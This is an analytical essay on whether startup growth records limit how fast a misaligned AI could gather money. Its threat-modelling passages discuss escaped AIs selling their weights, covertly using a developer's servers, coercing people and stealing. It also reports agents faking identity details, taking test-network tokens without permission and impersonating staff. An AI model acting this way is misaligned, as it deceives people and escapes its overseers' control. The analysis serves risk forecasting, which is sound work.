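No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so an AI cannot own shares, employ anyone or be sued. Delaware, where many US companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one human director. An AI could prepare a US public company's accounts, but the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify them.

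Courts have also held companies responsible for their AI systems. *Principals* (D’Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", rejected that argument and made the airline pay.

Argentina may go further than other countries. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill to create a type of company for businesses run by AI, according to *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026). Even this bill would require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*), so it would give an AI much less than the "A-corp" that *How to Count AIs* discusses.

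An AI could get around these limits by finding one person willing to own a company for it. In Andon Labs' online experiment, the AIs started with bank accounts and $1,000 per business, so someone else had supplied the legal identity and the capital. An AI without such a person would have to lie about who it was. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth on a sign-up form, calling it "a false statement about identity", but Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented ones. Opening a bank account would be harder, because banks usually check identity documents.

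## Whether the records set an upper bound for an AI

The main reason to treat the growth records as an upper bound is that so many people have tried to build fast-growing companies. Stripe alone serves more than 5 million businesses. If an AI were better at business than 99.9% of their owners, about 5,000 owners would still be better than it, and presumably most of them have never grown a company nearly as fast as Lovable.

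The companies that set these records could also open bank accounts, sign contracts and take investors' money. An AI acting alone could do these things only by lying about who it was or by finding a person to help.

An AI that wanted to stay hidden would also find it harder to grow fast, because fast growth usually depends on attention. Lovable's staff promoted it on social media, and its users showed strangers the apps they had built with it. A hidden AI could advertise a product without revealing who ran it, as Medvi did for more than a year. But Medvi's owner was hidden only from the public, and he had given at least one partner a personal guarantee. An AI could also spread its sales over hundreds of small sellers so that none attracted much attention, but each would start without customers or reviews.

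Probably the best argument for the bound is that people can use AI too. If the misaligned AI is a copy of a model that anyone can rent, an honest founder could give the rented model the same work and also supply a name, a bank account and a second opinion. Lovable, Cursor and Medvi all combined people with AI, so the misaligned AI would have to beat teams that already had similar abilities. The argument doesn't apply if the AI is much more capable than any model on sale, and it is weaker if the AI would break laws that most founders obey.

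### How often new records should appear

The record time to $100 million has fallen repeatedly, which is an obvious objection to treating the latest record as a bound. Probability theory gives a way to judge how much this matters.

Suppose each company's speed is drawn at random from the same distribution, unaffected by the speeds of the others. If one more company starts after n others, each of the n + 1 companies is equally likely to be the fastest, so the newest has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, calls this the "stick-shuffling" argument, because it is like asking whether the last stick in a shuffled row is the longest. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so a forecaster can use it without knowing how common fast growth is.

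Records therefore quickly become rare. The tenth company has a 10% chance of setting one, and the hundredth a 1% chance. A series of 100 companies contains about five records on average, and a series of a million only about 14.

If a misaligned AI started after 5 million ordinary businesses, its chance of setting a record would be about 1 in 5 million, assuming that its speed came from the same distribution as theirs and that the distribution hadn't changed over time. This argument for treating the records as an upper bound depends on both assumptions.

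The second assumption looks doubtful for software startups. If the fastest company to reach $100 million in each year counts as one draw, starting with Salesforce in 2004, the chance of a new record in any given year should have been about 5% by the early 2020s. Yet Wiz set one in 2022, and Cursor and Lovable did so in 2025. The chance of at least two record years between 2022 and 2025 would have been a little over 1%. The records are some evidence of change, but that figure overstates how surprising they are, because they are the reason for looking at those four years and the companies measured their times in different ways.

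A growing number of attempts could also produce frequent records. In *Records in a changing world*, Krug gives the chance of a record in year *n* as the number of new attempts that year divided by all attempts so far. If the number of new attempts grows by a factor of *a* each year, this chance settles at (*a* − 1)/*a*. Krug describes how a researcher named Yang applied this to Olympic records. Yang estimated that the population supplying athletes grew by about 8% between Games, which would give a record at about 7% of Games in the long run. Athletes broke records much more often, so population growth could not be the whole explanation.

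For startups, growth in the number of attempts could explain more. Carey reports that Delaware C corporations, a common legal form for US startups, grew by an average of 41% year over year during a recent six months. If this figure refers to new registrations, and they had grown that fast for many years, the chance of a new record in any given year would be 29%. Two record years out of four would then be unremarkable, with a probability of about one in three. But six months of growth in a boom is a poor guide to the previous two decades.

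However, more attempts would not make the typical company grow faster, and Stripe reports that businesses joining in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those joining in 2024. More new companies also joined Stripe in 2025 than ever before. So there were probably more attempts, and the typical one probably grew faster, though the figures might partly reflect a change in which companies choose Stripe.

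Wergen explains that if typical speeds keep improving steadily, the chance of a new record levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. The current record would then be temporary. Krug shows that a widening spread of results also produces extra records, even if the average stays the same. This could happen if AI helped a few startups enormously and most very little.

The margin of a new record depends on how quickly extreme speeds become rarer, not on the chance of a record. If companies twice as fast are always four times as rare, a quarter of new records will be at least twice as fast as the previous one. A new record of four months, half of Lovable's eight, would then not be especially strange.

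Lovable's time is also the wrong bound because it is a record only for software startups, and other businesses have been faster. Binance probably reached the equivalent of $100 million a year within about six months of its launch in 2017, and Moderna sold $100 million worth of vaccine in less than two weeks in 2020. An AI could choose any business, so the bound would have to come from all of them. It is less clear that records have kept falling across all businesses.

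### What the AI's own weights are worth

*Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, which Mark Xu based on interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that a misaligned AI that escaped with a copy of its own weights might start with a valuable asset. Xu compares the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. That is only a ten-thousandth of the fund's money, but if the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, that knowledge could be worth closer to a tenth of the fund, and rival funds might pay for it.

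Xu then estimates what the weights would be worth to a rival of the AI's developer:

1. Training the model cost $1 trillion, and a monopoly on selling it is worth one to three times that amount.
2. A second seller cuts the total profit in half.
3. The rival expects to win between 10% and 50% of the market.

Xu concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival. The lower figure is correctly calculated as a tenth of half of $1 trillion. The upper figure seems to be twice what it should be, because half of half of $3 trillion is $750 billion. The apparent error matters little to the question about company records, since even 1% of the lower figure would be $500 million.

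Xu uses a model's training cost as a guide to its value because he expects investors to see powerful AI coming. They would then bid up chip prices and researchers' pay until a new model returned perhaps three times its cost, rather than thirty.

If Xu is right, company revenue is the wrong comparison for such an AI. A startup's revenue grows slowly at first because the startup has to build a product and find customers one at a time. The AI would already have the product and might need only one buyer. Cursor's owners similarly needed only one buyer, SpaceX, when they sold the whole company for many times its annual revenue.

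Competition could reduce the price much more than Xu assumes. Ben Pace pointed out in a comment on the essay that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu replied that he was unsure what would happen in practice.

The weights would also lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the value of the weights fell at the same rate, weights worth $50 billion would be worth about $4 billion after one year and $300 million after two. An AI that spent a year looking for a buyer could lose most of that value, though it might still have more than any startup earns in its first year.

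Completing the sale might be the hardest part. A buyer would want to test the model before paying billions for it, but a buyer with the weights could copy them and refuse to pay, and the AI couldn't sue. A large company would also risk prosecution for buying stolen property, while a criminal buyer might not be able to pay nearly as much. There would probably be some demand, since customers already break Anthropic's terms, apparently to train their own models on Claude's answers. But those customers can get much of what they want by paying for ordinary access.

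So the argument is strongest for an unreleased model well ahead of its competitors. If the model is already on sale, or a free one is nearly as good, few buyers would have much reason to take the risk.

### What large numbers of copies could earn

Holden Karnofsky's argument rests on how many copies of an AI could run at once. In his Cold Takes post, he imagines an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google.

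The speed of the fastest startup hardly matters for an AI with 300 million copies working. If each copy made a profit of $1, together they would have $300 million. Karnofsky expects them to earn far more, for example by doing research or trading in financial markets, and to spend the money on running more copies.

Newer estimates of the number of copies are lower. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if the agents used efficient open models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million workers, doing only the tasks that AI can already do. A method based on the computing power of a human brain gives about 100,000, which is still more than 2,000 times Lovable's staff when it reached $100 million.

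These estimates describe an AI with access to a developer's computers. An escaped copy with $10,000 could rent only a few chips, and would have to earn the money for more. Karnofsky's scenario therefore applies better to AIs still inside a company than to an escaped copy. He suggests that AIs inside a company might use its servers for their own purposes while appearing to do their assigned work.

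People could turn off the AIs' servers once they noticed. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around it. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, so that these appeared to belong to a person. That is plausible for hundreds of millions of copies already working throughout the economy, but less so for a few copies that nobody has a reason to help.

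Having more copies also helps more with some kinds of work than others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one. Two teams make faster progress than one only if they can divide the problem into different tasks and combine the results.

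The same distinction applies to a business. Ten copies of an AI can answer ten times as many customers, but if they all think of the same invoice-reading product, they will compete with one another. Trammell also notes that copies of the same model tend to have similar biases, and that some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish. Adding copies wouldn't shorten a three-month audit period.

The quality of each copy's work matters too. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of AI agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and web apps. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. Suppose an AI sold such work for $500 a project and customers paid only for work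 that met this standard. To earn $100 million, it would need 200,000 successful projects, and at a 15.8% success rate it would disappoint more than a million other customers. Bad reviews would probably end the business long before that. But the AI could choose the projects it did best, and the success rate is rising fast.

Copying also means that an AI's total income could be high even if none of its businesses grew quickly. If it ran 10,000 shops that each sold $10,000 of goods a year, its sales would total $100 million, though none of the shops would appear on a list of fast-growing companies. The record for a single company therefore doesn't limit what many companies could make together. But this works only if the typical shop makes money. Andon Labs' 15 online businesses lost money overall, so more copies of them would have increased the loss.

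### Money from trading, theft and gifts

Most of the companies that set these growth records were not trying to accumulate cash, so their revenue is a poor measure of how much an AI could keep. But that doesn't imply that an AI would make sales any sooner.

An AI that made money by trading wouldn't need to win customers, but its profits would depend on how much it could invest. Turning $10,000 into $100 million takes 13.3 doublings, twice as many as a company needs to go from $1 million to $100 million, so an AI that started small would need extraordinary returns to get rich quickly. With ordinary returns, growth can be slow. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu writes that a hedge fund employee whose money grew twice as fast as the fund's would catch up with it in 13 years. A commenter called Hoagy points out that this would take nearly 200 years if the fund earned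 5% a year and the employee 10%.

Theft can be much faster than earning revenue. The North Korean hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took more than $6 billion in a single attack. An AI acting alone might not manage the same, and it would also have to spend the money without being traced. Even so, revenue records don't measure how quickly a capable hacker can get money.

There are small signs that AI agents will take what they haven't been given. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was working on a crypto trading app in June. When it couldn't get free tokens to test the app, it used wallets that already had some, without permission. The tokens were for a test network and had little real value. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three events in October in which agents in an outside evaluation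 probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. Neither case shows that the agents could steal large sums, but both are reasons not to assume that an AI would limit itself to selling things.

People could also give an AI money, as investors did with Anthropic before it had a product. But those investors trusted the founders, while an anonymous AI would have to mislead investors or find people who wanted to help it.

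Donald Hobson, another commenter on Xu's essay, objects to comparing resources at all. A company may own money on paper while someone else controls how it is used. An AI inside a company might therefore control far more money than it could earn.

### Judging the bound

The records don't set a hard limit for an AI. Startups have broken earlier records several times, and nothing about how an AI earns money makes the current ones impossible to beat.

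Whether the records are an upper bound under present conditions depends on what the AI does. They probably are for an AI that has today's abilities, no human partner and almost no money, and that sells products while hiding that it is an AI. It would most likely be far slower than the record-setting companies, since AI agents still struggle to make a profit from much simpler businesses even when given money and bank accounts. Binance's time would be a safer upper bound than Lovable's, because an AI could disregard the law as Binance did.

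The upper bound is much less reliable if a person agrees to act as the owner, since Medvi's two employees bought most of what they lacked from other firms. It is even less reliable for an AI that is well ahead of every model on sale. It does not apply to theft or the sale of weights, or to AIs that can already use a developer's computers.

The records work best as a benchmark for forecasts. An AI that reached $100 million in annual sales eight months after its first $1 million would match the fastest-growing software startup known. A forecast of such fast growth needs a specific justification, such as an ability that competitors can't rent. A forecast of two or three years needs less justification, though it would still put the AI among the most successful startups.

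Several observations would weaken the case for a ceiling on sales:

- An AI runs a real business at a profit for several months, including the cost of its computing, while people do no more than the law requires.
- Someone with little money and no reputation beats Lovable's time by leaving nearly all the decisions to an AI.
- AI agents pass most of the freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's test.
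- Agents regularly get past banks' identity checks, or a country lets companies operate without any responsible person.

A confirmed case of an AI stealing millions of dollars and keeping control of the money would make company growth much less relevant to how fast an AI could gather resources, even though it would provide little evidence about sales.

The case for treating the records as an upper bound could also get stronger. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how much faster they make progress. A similar test with businesses could show whether extra copies soon duplicate one another's work. Banks and cloud companies could tighten their checks on new customers, which would make it harder for an AI to operate under a false name.

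A few years without a new record would be only moderate evidence that startups had stopped getting faster. Five years without one after 2025 would have a probability of about 81% if the distribution of startup speeds had stopped changing and the number of new startups stayed level, and about 18% if there were still a 29% chance of a record every year. Such a gap would therefore be between four and five times as likely under the first assumption, which is not enough to convince someone who starts out confident that AI is making startups faster.
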